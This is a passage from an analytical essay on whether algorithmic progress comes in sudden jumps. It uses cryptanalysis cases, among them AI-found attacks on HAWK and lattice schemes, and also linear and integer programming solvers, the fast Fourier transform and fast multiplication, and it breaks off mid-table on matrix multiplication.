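The fairest comparison excludes the special fields and uses the 923-bit and 1,303-bit fields, which are from the same family. The larger one took roughly a thousandth of the computation less than two years later. That saving equals 20 years of hardware progress, and it understates the gain because the larger field was harder.

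Unlike SIKE, this problem has an earlier trend for comparison. The record rose from 401 bits in 1992 to 923 in 2012, or about 26 bits a year. It then rose from 923 to 4,404 bits in 19 months. That step would have taken more than 130 years at the earlier linear rate, or about 37 years at the earlier percentage growth rate. It is a clear discontinuity on either curve, although it was not quite a single result, because several teams contributed a series of improvements.

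Cryptographers cared about these fields mainly because of pairings, functions that turn a problem about points on an elliptic curve into one about a finite field. From about 2000, designers used pairings to build new kinds of encryption, including one in which a person's email address serves as the public key. Designers often chose curves of small characteristic because pairings on them were fast to compute. But anyone who can compute logarithms in the field can break a scheme built this way. The 4,404-bit field belonged to a curve that its designers had thought would take about 2¹²⁸ steps to attack.

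The effect on another curve took longer to appear. A 2013 analysis concluded that the new methods did not weaken it at its actual size. In 2014 Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Zumbrägel organised the calculation better, which cut the estimated length of an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁵⁹. An algorithm with a better growth rate can therefore go from giving no advantage at a fixed size to greatly weakening a scheme in about a year, without faster hardware.

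Designers abandoned small-characteristic pairings for fields with large primes. Few products seem to have depended on the broken curves, and Diffie-Hellman with large primes was unaffected. So Christiano could say that the exact problem had little commercial value, but not that nobody had studied it. Number theorists had competed to set records for three decades, and pairings had given them another reason to work on it for more than ten years.

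The objection that these fields have special structure is correct, and cryptographers had recommended longer keys for them since Coppersmith's attack. But every fast algorithm exploits some structure. The factorisation of *x*³ − *x* and its larger relatives had been in algebra textbooks for generations, and nobody had seen how to use it on this problem. If we can dismiss a case because of structure that people discover only through the breakthrough, no case could ever count against Christiano's view.

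### HAWK

NIST opened another competition in 2022, for digital signatures. One candidate was HAWK, from a team that included Léo Ducas and other researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI. HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. It takes the simplest lattice, whose points have whole-number coordinates, and disguises it with a rotation that only the signer knows.

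HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a Claude model then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry of the lattice, which is a way of moving the lattice onto itself, as a quarter-turn does with a square grid. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit such a symmetry, but not whether an attacker could feasibly find one in HAWK. One of the AI agents on the project dismissed the idea as infeasible, and a second worked out how to use it. The researcher who supervised them had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

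The new attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, a small version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. That is a factor of 67 million, or 52 years of hardware progress. Larger versions remain impractical to break because the attack still takes exponential time, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, which would remove much of its appeal. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on July 29, 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack (The Hacker News, 2026).

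Nobody used HAWK outside research, and the scheme was only about four years old, so it fits the description of a young problem with special structure. But experts reviewed it for two years without finding a weakness that an outsider to the field and a team of AI agents found in less than three days of working time. This suggests that expert review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

Claude's other results suggest that age and scrutiny do help protect a scheme. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, scrambles data in at least ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin is left. Claude made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, which equals 15 to 19 years of hardware progress. But nobody can run the attack, because it needs the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. LEA, a less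 studied cipher, is an international standard for small devices and has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 of those rounds took 2⁸⁶ steps, while Claude's takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic describes this result as preliminary, and it doesn't affect the full cipher, so its only value is as a warning.

### The disclosures of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. ML-KEM helps establish shared keys, and ML-DSA creates and checks signatures (MeriTalk, *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, like the 2013 algorithm for discrete logarithms.

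It is a galactic algorithm at the sizes in use. Researchers who had reviewed the work told NPR that an attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). A group of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack would take much more computing power than the best attacks already known, which are themselves impractical.

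IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* gives a further reason. Both standards build their lattices from blocks. The new attack becomes relatively stronger as the blocks get bigger, but the standards keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks for more security. The cryptographers expect improvements to the attack soon. We should take that seriously because the pairing curve looked safe in 2013 but not in 2014, although Anthropic tried and failed to extend its method to the real standards.

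A separate discovery may matter far more. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have not named the affected schemes and are withholding the methods and exact dates of discovery.

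The reactions are the best public evidence of how serious the findings are. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that US security agencies concluded that recent AI advances do not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. NIST also plans to retire older methods faster but has given no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that on December 3 Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Their decision might be a clue to what the labs found, or only a precaution.

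If the weaknesses do concern elliptic curves, the usual reasons for discounting a break would not apply, because cryptographers have studied these curves since 1985 and much of the world's online commerce depends on them. But even a modest speedup could justify an early move to new standards, because replacing cryptography takes years and attackers can store today's messages to decrypt later. Until someone publishes the size of the speedup, this is only a possible counterexample to Christiano's claim.

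### Why a successful attack looks sudden

People adopt a cipher because nobody knows how to break it. If researchers make steady progress against a candidate, its designers lengthen the keys or give up, and it never becomes a famous broken cipher. The famous broken ciphers are therefore the ones whose attacks stayed far from success until one succeeded. Users of linear programming and SAT solvers will pay for a method that is 20% faster, whereas a thief has no use for an attack that still needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, even if the previous best needed 2¹⁰⁸.

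This selection makes cryptography a poor guide to how often sudden progress occurs on useful problems. Even within cryptography, broken schemes get more attention than schemes that hold. Attacks broke two of NIST's 15 finalists and alternates in 2022, but AES has gone 25 years without a practical attack on the full cipher.

Selection doesn't make the jumps any smaller, though. It explains why the attack on SIKE surprised people, but not why a theorem from 1997 could save a factor of 10¹⁹. It also doesn't explain the jump in discrete logarithms, where researchers had published records at every size they could reach and the trend had been visible for 20 years.

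Secrecy adds a different bias, because the dates in this field are often only the dates on which someone chose to publish, and intelligence agencies and companies may know about an attack long before then. IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, in 1974 and kept it quiet at the request of the National Security Agency. Academics rediscovered and published it around 1990, so an advance that looked sudden to the public was already about 16 years old.

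## Linear and integer programming

Published ideas can go unused for decades. A powerful method for integer programming was published about 40 years before companies selling integer programming software adopted it. Old versions of that software still run, so we know fairly well how much users gained.

Suppose a workshop earns $100 on each chair and $200 on each table. The owner has time to make at most five pieces of furniture a week, and can sell at most two more tables than chairs. If *x* is the number of chairs and *y* the number of tables, the owner wants to maximize 100*x* + 200*y* while keeping *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and *y* − *x* ≤ 2. This is a linear program, because the profit and the limits involve only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. The best plan is 1.5 chairs and 3.5 tables, for a profit of $850.

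If the owner can sell only whole pieces, the problem becomes an integer program, and the best plan is two chairs and three tables, for $800. Rounding doesn't reliably find this plan. Rounding both numbers up gives six pieces, which is too many, and rounding both down earns only $700. A mixed-integer program requires only some of the variables to be whole numbers. The slides *Valid Inequalities for Mixed Integer Linear Programs* include a mixed-integer version of this example.

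### Three ways to solve a linear program

On a graph, the owner's possible plans fill a four-sided region. Its corners are at no furniture, two tables, five chairs, and the best plan. Some corner always gives the highest profit, so the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner while the profit rises. Here it can go from $0 to $400 to $850. It stops there because both neighbouring corners, at $400 and $500, give less profit.

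Dantzig worked for the US Air Force, and military logistics had created demand for solutions to such problems before any computer could provide them. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that the first substantial application, a 77-variable problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet, took 120 person-days of hand calculation. By 1955 programs could handle 101 constraints. By the early 1960s they could handle 1,024, and oil companies were using them heavily. The main idea therefore came before the machines needed to exploit it and became more useful as they improved, as Christiano would expect.

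In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that the simplex method can take exponentially many steps on contrived problems. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that another approach, the ellipsoid method, never does. It surrounds the region that satisfies the constraints with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and tests the centre. If the centre breaks a constraint, the method discards the half on the wrong side and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With 1,000 variables, though, each step shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by only about 0.05%.

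Shanno (2012) recalls in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?* that the proof caused great excitement, and that a *New York Times* article wrongly credited Khachiyan with solving the travelling-salesman problem. But programmers soon found the method extremely slow, and *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation has performed satisfactorily. Only the worst-case guarantee was new, as with the recent factoring proofs. This is one of the exceptions Christiano allowed.

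Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs published a method in 1984 that had a better guarantee and was practical. It starts at a point inside the region and distorts the region so that the point is at its centre. It then steps in the direction that improves the profit fastest, stops short of the walls, and repeats. Each step takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a large system of equations, but a few dozen steps are often enough.

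### How much interior-point methods gained

In 1985 Karmarkar told a conference that his algorithm would be 50 to 100 times faster than the best simplex programs, a gain equal to 11 to 13 years of hardware progress. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, built a commercial system called KORBX around the algorithm and priced it in the millions of dollars. Shanno, who had helped write a rival interior-point program called OB1, says that KORBX did worse when the two teams' results were compared in 1989. Shanno is not a neutral source, but Bixby also describes KORBX as largely a commercial failure.

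The most informative timings come from an airline's problem of assigning aircraft to flights, with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. In 1987 Robert Bixby ran the first version of CPLEX, a simplex program, on it for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding a plan that met all the constraints. OB1 solved it in 20 minutes, and a colleague advised Bixby to give up on simplex.

Bixby tried the dual simplex method instead. Every linear program has a mirror image, its dual, which puts prices on the limits. In the workshop, for example, time to make one more piece is worth $150. The dual simplex method in effect searches the corners of this second problem. Bixby's team also improved the rule for choosing the next corner. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, gives times for a later version of CPLEX, all on one workstation:

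| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Original (primal) simplex | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, standard rule | 2,440 |
| Interior-point | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, improved rule | 273 |

On a problem where simplex was notoriously bad, the interior-point method was 20 times faster than the original simplex method, a gain equal to about nine years of hardware progress. But the improved dual simplex method was five times faster than the interior-point method. On a crew-scheduling model with 1.3 million variables, a modern interior-point program takes 26 seconds and primal simplex takes 93, a gain of less than four times.

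So Karmarkar's claim was true at best of some problems, and simplex programs had largely caught up within about ten years, though in 1994 *Commentary—Theory and Practice for Interior-Point Methods* still put interior-point methods ahead on many very large problems in which each constraint involves only a few variables. Karmarkar's indirect effect may have been as large as the direct one, because the competition revived work on simplex programs, which many people had considered finished. Some of the improvements that followed came from older ideas that had been little used. Carlton Lemke had proposed the dual simplex method in 1954, but until about 1990 programmers used it almost exclusively to re-solve the linear programs that arise in solving integer programs.

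The idea of going through the interior also predates Karmarkar. The Soviet mathematician I. I. Dikin published a simpler version in 1967 and proved in 1974 that it reaches the best solution. Vanderbei and Lagarias (1990) point out in *I. I. Dikin's Convergence Result for the Affine-Scaling Algorithm* that Western researchers did not reinvent it for almost 20 years. They add that all the serious large-scale programs of the time used this simpler version rather than Karmarkar's own. According to Shanno, even KORBX used it.

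A related idea was available in English. In 1968 Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick published a full theory of barrier methods, which stay inside the feasible region by adding a penalty that grows near its boundary. They doubted that the methods could compete with simplex on linear programs. By the early 1980s, almost everyone in the field regarded barrier methods as obsolete, according to *The interior-point revolution in optimization*.

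Shanno explains that 1960s computers had too little memory for the large systems of equations in each step of an interior-point method, and that nobody had yet developed good ways to solve these systems while storing only the non-zero numbers. Interior-point methods would probably have performed worse than simplex at the problem sizes then in use, much as the number field sieve would have performed worse than the quadratic sieve in 1988. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that linear programming lost 17 years because nobody in the West read Dikin.

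Bixby estimates that between 1988 and 2004, algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster on linear programs, or 66% faster each year, while machines became 1,600 times faster. The gain from algorithms was much larger on one production-planning model with 1.6 million variables. On the same processor, the 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version an hour and a half, and the 2003 version 59 seconds. But that 43,500-fold gain is another case of measuring at the wrong problem size, because the 1988 version needed a month even on a processor far faster than any desktop computer of its time.

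### Branches and cuts

Integer programs are harder, and most solvers handle them by solving a series of linear programs. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig described the basic method, now called branch and bound, in 1960. In the workshop example, the solver first ignores the whole-number rule and gets 1.5 chairs. No whole-number plan has between one and two chairs, so the solver splits the problem in two. The best plan earns $700 with at most one chair and $800 with at least two. Both plans happen to use whole numbers, so the solver can stop and choose the $800 plan.

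In larger problems most branches split again and again, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. The solver saves work by dropping any branch whose linear program can't beat the best whole-number plan so far. Once it has found the $800 plan, for example, it never has to split a branch whose plans could earn at most $700.

Cutting planes shrink the region instead. Adding the workshop's two limits eliminates *x* and leaves 2*y* ≤ 7, so *y* is at most 3.5. But the number of tables has to be whole, so *y* is at most 3. This new constraint, called a cut, removes the plan with 3.5 tables without removing any whole-number plan. With the cut, the best solution of the linear program is two chairs and three tables, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

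In 1954 Dantzig and two colleagues used cuts designed for the travelling-salesman problem to solve an instance with 48 cities. In 1958 Ralph Gomory presented a way to find cuts automatically for any integer program, using equations left over from the simplex calculation. One such equation here is *y* = 3.5 − 0.5*s* − 0.5*t*, where *s* and *t* are the unused amounts of the two limits. For whole-number plans, *s* and *t* are whole numbers too, and they can't both be zero, because *y* would then be 3.5. Therefore *s* + *t* is at least 1, so *y* is at most 3. Gomory extended the method to mixed-integer programs in 1960.

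*The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts* (Cornuéjols, 2012) reports that Gomory could at first solve only problems with four or five variables, on a computer with about 100 characters of memory. On larger problems, the method was unpredictable and sometimes ran for a very long time. In 1963 Gomory described the mixed-integer cuts as almost completely untested on computers. Hardly anyone tested them over the next 30 years, yet they gained a thoroughly bad reputation and textbooks dismissed them.

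Meanwhile, people were paying for integer programming. By 1968, British Petroleum was using it to plan refinery investments, and the UK's National Coal Board was using it to choose which mines to close. Their software used branch and bound without cutting planes. Commercial solvers improved in the early 1970s, but their basic methods for integer programs then stayed largely the same until the late 1990s.

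In 1983 Harlan Crowder, Ellis Johnson and Manfred Padberg added other kinds of cuts to IBM's commercial solver and solved real problems that had seemed intractable. Tony Van Roy and Laurence Wolsey did something similar with another commercial solver in 1987. Despite these results, the solvers on sale didn't change, according to Bixby.

Gomory's own cuts were neglected until 1993, when Gérard Cornuéjols persuaded a doctoral student, Sebastian Ceria, to try them. Branch and bound alone solved 55% of a standard set of test problems, and adding the cuts raised that to 86%. The paper appeared in 1996, after one referee had objected that it contained nothing new and another had distrusted the results enough to ask for the code.

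Cornuéjols gives three reasons why the cuts worked this time. Gomory had added cuts one at a time and used them alone, while Ceria added many at once and combined them with branching. Linear programming software had also become more numerically stable, so small rounding errors were less likely to produce a cut that removed the right answer. Researchers could have tried the first two changes in the 1960s, but they didn't yet have the more stable software. The avoidable delay was therefore probably closer to 15 years, counting from the 1983 demonstration, than to 40.

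### The release that used the backlog

Bixby measured the effect in 2007 by running twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on identical computers. The test used 1,892 real-world models and allowed each run up to 30,000 seconds. For each pair of consecutive versions, Bixby calculated the geometric mean speedup on the models that at least one of the two could solve.

Almost every version of CPLEX was a clear improvement. Version 2.1 was about 3.1 times faster than its predecessor, and version 3.0 nearly 5.5 times faster, mainly because the dual simplex method had matured. Version 6.5 was by far the largest step, at more than ten times the speed of version 6.0. Bixby dates it to 1998 and Cornuéjols to 1999. For that version, CPLEX's developers had gone systematically through three decades of published research and implemented as much of it as they could, rather than relying on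 a single new discovery.

Cuts seem to have mattered most. In a test of the 2002 version on 106 models, turning off all cuts made CPLEX 54 times slower. Turning off presolve, which simplifies a model before the search, made it 11 times slower, and turning off the heuristics that look for good solutions early made it 1.5 times slower. Gomory's mixed-integer cuts were the most valuable of the eight kinds, although removing them alone made CPLEX only 2.5 times slower. The slowdowns from removing each kind separately multiply to about 10, far less than 54, because the remaining cuts partly make up for the missing kind. For the same reason, nobody can say exactly how much of the tenfold jump is due to Gomory's cuts.

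A tenfold jump is modest by the measures used for other problems. Versions 2.1 and 3.0 alone had made CPLEX about 17 times faster since 1991, an average of 50% a year up to 1998. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals at most about six years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

But an average over nearly two thousand models can hide much larger jumps, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* cites this averaging as one reason progress in the field looks smooth. Bixby and colleagues also compared the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX on 758 models. The average speedup was about 12-fold, but on models that had taken the older version more than 27 hours it was 528-fold, equal to 18 years of hardware progress. The 528-fold figure covers several releases and is somewhat inflated, because models that are unusually hard for one solver are often easier for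 any other. Even so, users with hard problems saw a far larger speedup than the average.

Multiplying all the steps from 1991 to 2007 gives a speedup of more than 29,000 times. On a log scale, version 6.5 accounts for about 22% of it. Christiano's rough guess was that 10% of progress comes from big jumps, but that was an average over many problems, and this problem, as Katja Grace remarked, gained attention because it improved.

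Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX directly on 1,734 models and found an average speedup of only 68, far below 29,000. The direct figure is probably too low, because the old version solved just 15% of a similar set within the time limit and nobody knows how long it would have taken on the rest. The 29,000 is probably too high. It multiplies the speedups between successive versions, each measured on a different set of models that includes those the newer version has only just become able to solve, so it doesn't describe the gain on any particular model. Bixby also had a commercial interest in reporting large speedups, as a founder of CPLEX and later of its competitor Gurobi.

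### Progress since 2001

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) made a better-controlled comparison in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran several commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer, and counted only the fastest solver of each generation on each problem. To measure hardware separately, they ran old software on both a modern computer and a Pentium III.

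| Problem | Period | Measured by | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1988–2004 | Bixby | 3,300× | 1,600× |
| Linear | 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 9× | 20× |
| Mixed-integer | 1991–2007 | Bixby, multiplying the steps | 29,000× | not measured |
| Mixed-integer | 1991–2007 | Lodi, first version against last | 68× | not measured |
| Mixed-integer | 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 50× | 20× |

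For mixed-integer programs, a 50-fold speedup in 20 years is about 22% a year. This figure covers only problems that both the old and new solvers could solve within 24 hours. Of 240 problems in a standard collection from 2017, the old solvers failed on 149 even on the modern computer, while the new ones solved these in an average of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues show that including such failures makes the measured speedup depend heavily on the time limit and the penalty for failing. If a failure is counted as taking the full time limit, the speedup on this collection is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. If it is counted as taking a hundred times the limit, the 24-hour figure rises to 8,125.

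Some biases favour the new solvers. Their developers had tuned them on these same collections, and the new solvers could use eight processor cores, while the old mixed-integer ones used one. So part of the algorithmic gain is adaptation to newer hardware, as in chess and SAT solving.

Koch and colleagues also say that a hard problem first goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of a better algorithm, and then gets steadily faster to solve until people consider it easy. In 2008, no solver could handle a publicly available linear program with 29 million variables. In 2009 someone solved it in 139 days, and about ten years later it took 16.5 hours. Progress therefore looks sudden to someone who needs to solve just one such problem, even if it looks like a trend to a company that sells solvers to thousands of customers.

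Progress in linear programming slowed after rapid gains in the 1990s. Bixby reports no significant algorithmic improvement between 2004 and about 2015, then a speedup of about three times on large models by 2022. Graphics processors may change this. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes their growing and effective use on linear programs. The same paper estimates that solving mixed-integer programs has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, including hardware gains, and attributes this to an accumulation of many techniques.

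### An early idea with a late effect

Gomory found general-purpose cuts several years before companies began paying for integer programming, so the discovery came before the problem mattered, as Christiano's claim requires. But users got most of the benefit decades later, much of it in a single software release. An early discovery leads to smooth progress only if people switch to the new method as soon as it becomes faster. Here they didn't, because the method had a bad reputation, existing software was hard to modify, and few people tested it.

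An early discovery therefore doesn't rule out a late jump. One also has to know whether people have tried the idea at today's sizes with today's tools. In principle such a jump is easier to foresee than a new discovery, because the method is already in print, and anyone who read the 1983 paper had good reason to expect better solvers. But Bixby thinks that before 1998 the leading researchers would have said no if asked whether a solver with default settings could soon handle a large share of real problems.

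## The fast Fourier transform and fast multiplication

Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out the main idea behind the fast Fourier transform around 1805, but most of the people who needed it learned of it only in 1965. That delay was about five times as long as the roughly three decades during which programmers neglected Gomory's cuts.

A Fourier transform takes a list of measurements, such as samples of a sound, and finds how much of each frequency they contain. The eight samples 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 go through two full cycles, so their transform is 4 at frequency 2 and 0 at nearly every other frequency. (It is also 4 at frequency 6, because eight samples can't distinguish six cycles from two cycles in the opposite direction.)

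Call the samples *x*₀ to *x*₇, and let *w* be the complex number that represents an eighth of a full turn. The output for frequency *k* is

X_k = *x*₀ + *x*₁*w*^*k* + *x*₂*w*^(2*k*) + … + *x*₇*w*^(7*k*)

Each of the eight outputs takes eight multiplications, so the direct method needs 64. For *n* samples it needs *n*². The fast Fourier transform (FFT) gets the same answer with less work:

1. Separate the even-numbered samples (*x*₀, *x*₂, *x*₄, *x*₆) from the odd-numbered ones, and transform each group of four. Call the results E and O.
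2. For *k* from 0 to 3, multiply O_k by *w*^*k*. Adding the product to E_k gives X_k. Subtracting it from E_k gives X_(k+4), because four more eighths of a turn is a half-turn, which only changes the sign. One multiplication therefore serves two outputs.
3. Transform the groups of four in the same way, by splitting them into groups of two and then into single samples.

The first split leaves two transforms that take 16 multiplications each, plus four more to combine them, for a total of 36. The second split reduces the total to 24 and the third to 12. In the example, the odd-numbered samples are all 0, so their transform is all 0 too. The even-numbered samples (1, −1, 1, −1) have the transform 0, 0, 4, 0. Combining the two transforms gives 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0.

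A longer list whose length *n* is a power of two needs log₂ *n* stages, each with *n*/2 of these combining steps (*Numerical and analytical strategies to propagate correlated uncertainties*, 2026). The running time is therefore of order *n* log *n*, and the saving grows from a factor of about 5 at 8 samples to 205 at 1,024.

### From Gauss to Cooley and Tukey

Gauss wanted to fit curves to the orbits of asteroids. For one of them, Pallas, he had 12 values, which he divided into groups of three and four. That takes roughly 84 multiplications instead of 144, a reduction by a factor of only 1.7. He left the method in a Latin manuscript, which his editors published after his death, in 1866. Hardly anyone noticed its importance until the 1970s.

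Others later rediscovered parts of the method. In 1942 the physicists Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos, who were studying how liquids scatter X-rays, described how to build a transform from two half-length ones. They estimated that the calculation took 10 minutes by hand for 8 coefficients and 140 minutes for 64. If the time had grown as *n*², 64 coefficients would have taken more than ten hours. In 1958 the statistician I. J. Good published a related method for lengths that split into factors with no common divisor.

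The version that spread began with a Cold War problem. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but couldn't agree on how to check for underground ones. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, wanted to detect them with seismometers outside the country conducting them. At a government advisory meeting in 1963, he saw the statistician John Tukey's notes on a faster Fourier transform and realised that it would make the seismic analysis practical. He asked James Cooley, a programmer at IBM, to implement the method, and told him it was for studying helium crystals. Cooley and Tukey published it in April 1965.

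By then, computers could handle thousands of samples. For 8,192 samples, the direct method needs 67 million multiplications and the FFT about 53,000, a 1,260-fold reduction. Engineers writing in 1967 reported a smaller practical gain. On an IBM 7094 computer, the FFT cut the running time from about half an hour to five seconds, a 360-fold speedup equivalent to 17 years of hardware progress.

However, few people had been doing the full calculation the slow way. Statisticians who wanted the strength of each frequency usually compared a record with shifted copies of itself and transformed the much shorter list of results. With shifts of up to a tenth of the record, this method takes 6.7 million multiplications for 8,192 samples. That is still 126 times as many as the FFT takes, a gap equal to 14 years of hardware progress. So the jump was above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold compared with either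 method.

The method spread quickly. Garwin promoted it energetically, and IBM didn't try to patent it. In June 1967 an engineering journal devoted a special issue to it. One reader of the 1965 paper, Philip Rudnick of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, wrote to say he already had a program with the same growth rate, based on Danielson and Lanczos.

Later improvements were small by comparison. The simple version above takes about 5*n* log₂ *n* additions and multiplications of ordinary numbers. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) reports that the best figure for lengths that are powers of two had fallen to 3.75*n* log₂ *n* by 2023. At 8,192 samples, the step from the direct method to the FFT accounts for about 96% of the total progress on a log scale. The FFT is therefore one of the rare leaps that Christiano's 10% average allows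 for.

### Did the idea come before it mattered?

Whether the fast Fourier transform came before or after it was useful depends on which discovery one counts. Gauss's came more than a century early. The 1965 discovery, which was the one that reached users, came after the problem mattered and gave those users a sudden jump in speed. People had been going to great trouble to do Fourier analysis long before then, and in the 1870s Lord Kelvin built a machine to do it for tide records.

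The avoidable delay probably began in the 1950s, when computers could run long transforms and the 1942 paper was already in print, so it lasted 10 or 15 years. Counting all 160 years would exaggerate the loss, because the FFT saves little work on a calculation with 12 values. The delay for Gomory's cuts was about as long but had a different cause. Textbooks dismissed Gomory's method, whereas the physicists, statisticians and programmers who could have used the FFT mostly didn't read one another's journals.

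The jump was also large partly because the FFT has a small crossover size. It is faster than direct computation at almost every length, whereas the number field sieve had no advantage at first. The speedup people missed by not using the FFT therefore grew each year as their computers became more powerful. This case supports Christiano's view of when people find ideas, but counts against his view of how smoothly users benefit.

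### Multiplying large integers

The school method of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. According to a University of Waterloo handout, Anatoly Karatsuba, a student in Moscow, found a faster method in 1960 and presented it in Andrey Kolmogorov's seminar, and Kolmogorov published it in 1962.

To multiply 23 by 41, the school method needs four small products, 2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1, while Karatsuba's method needs three. The first two are 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 1 = 3. The third is (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25, and subtracting the first two from it leaves 14, the sum of 2 × 1 and 3 × 4. The answer is 8 hundreds, 14 tens and 3 ones, or 943. For longer numbers, the method splits each number in half and uses the same trick on the halves, the quarters and so on, so multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes time of order *n*^1.58.

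In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used the FFT to make multiplication much faster still. Their method treats numbers as polynomials. For example, 23 becomes 2*x* + 3 and 41 becomes 4*x* + 1, with *x* equal to 10. The product of these polynomials is 8*x*² + 14*x* + 3. The method uses an FFT to evaluate both polynomials at many points, multiplies the two values at each point, and uses another FFT to recover the coefficients of the product. This avoids multiplying the original coefficients by one another.

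They also predicted that a method with a running time of *n* log *n* must exist. Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed this in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, with a method they announced in 2019. It turns the problem into Fourier transforms in many dimensions, with lengths that are all powers of two.

| Method | Year | Steps | Starts to win at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karatsuba | 1960 | *n*^1.58 | a few hundred digits |
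| Schönhage–Strassen | 1971 | *n* log *n* log log *n* | a few hundred thousand digits |
| Harvey–van der Hoeven | 2019 | *n* log *n* | about 10^(10³⁸) digits, in the published proof |

The crossover for Schönhage and Strassen's method is based on its use in a widely used software library, as reported by Communications of the ACM. According to Slashdot, David Harvey has said that multiplying two numbers of a billion digits each would take months with the school method and 30 seconds with Schönhage and Strassen's. If "months" means three, the speedup is about 260,000 times, or 36 years of hardware progress.

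But nobody multiplied billion-digit numbers in 1971. The record for pi was 500,000 digits, and computing it mostly meant dividing long numbers by short ones. People first used FFT multiplication to set pi records in the early 1980s. RSA, the first important commercial use of large multiplications, was invented in 1977 and needs only a few hundred digits, around the length at which Karatsuba's method becomes faster than schoolbook multiplication. So the ideas for fast integer multiplication came early, and people adopted them as their numbers grew, as Christiano's claim predicts.

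Slashdot's account suggests that the 2019 method could be faster for numbers with trillions of digits or more, but the proof guarantees this only for numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) bits. Harvey and van der Hoeven kept the proof simple and didn't try to minimise this figure, so the real crossover may be lower, but nobody has shown that it is low enough to be practical.

### Matrices and galactic algorithms

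A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two *n* by *n* matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second, so the usual method takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, and applying it repeatedly lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.807.

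For two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, Strassen's algorithm reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial'*. That equals about four years of hardware progress. The gain was smaller in 1969 because computers could only hold smaller matrices. The CDC 6600, one of the fastest computers of the 1960s, could store about 131,000 numbers, enough for three 209-by-209 matrices.

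Strassen's method uses one fewer block multiplication than the ordinary method but 14 more block additions, so one round reduces the total arithmetic only for matrices with about 16 rows or more. On the CDC 6600, that would have allowed four rounds and a speedup of at most 1.7 times, equivalent to about a year and a half of hardware progress. Modern machines are built to do ordinary matrix multiplication quickly, so Strassen's method usually becomes faster only at between several hundred and a few thousand rows. IBM and Cray included it in their mathematical software, but most programs still use the ordinary method. Strassen's idea therefore came well after people needed to multiply matrices, and it made little immediate difference.

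Theorists kept lowering the exponent. The table shows the number of multiplications each exponent would imply for 10,000 rows if the constant factors were all 1:

| Method | Exponent | Multiplications | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
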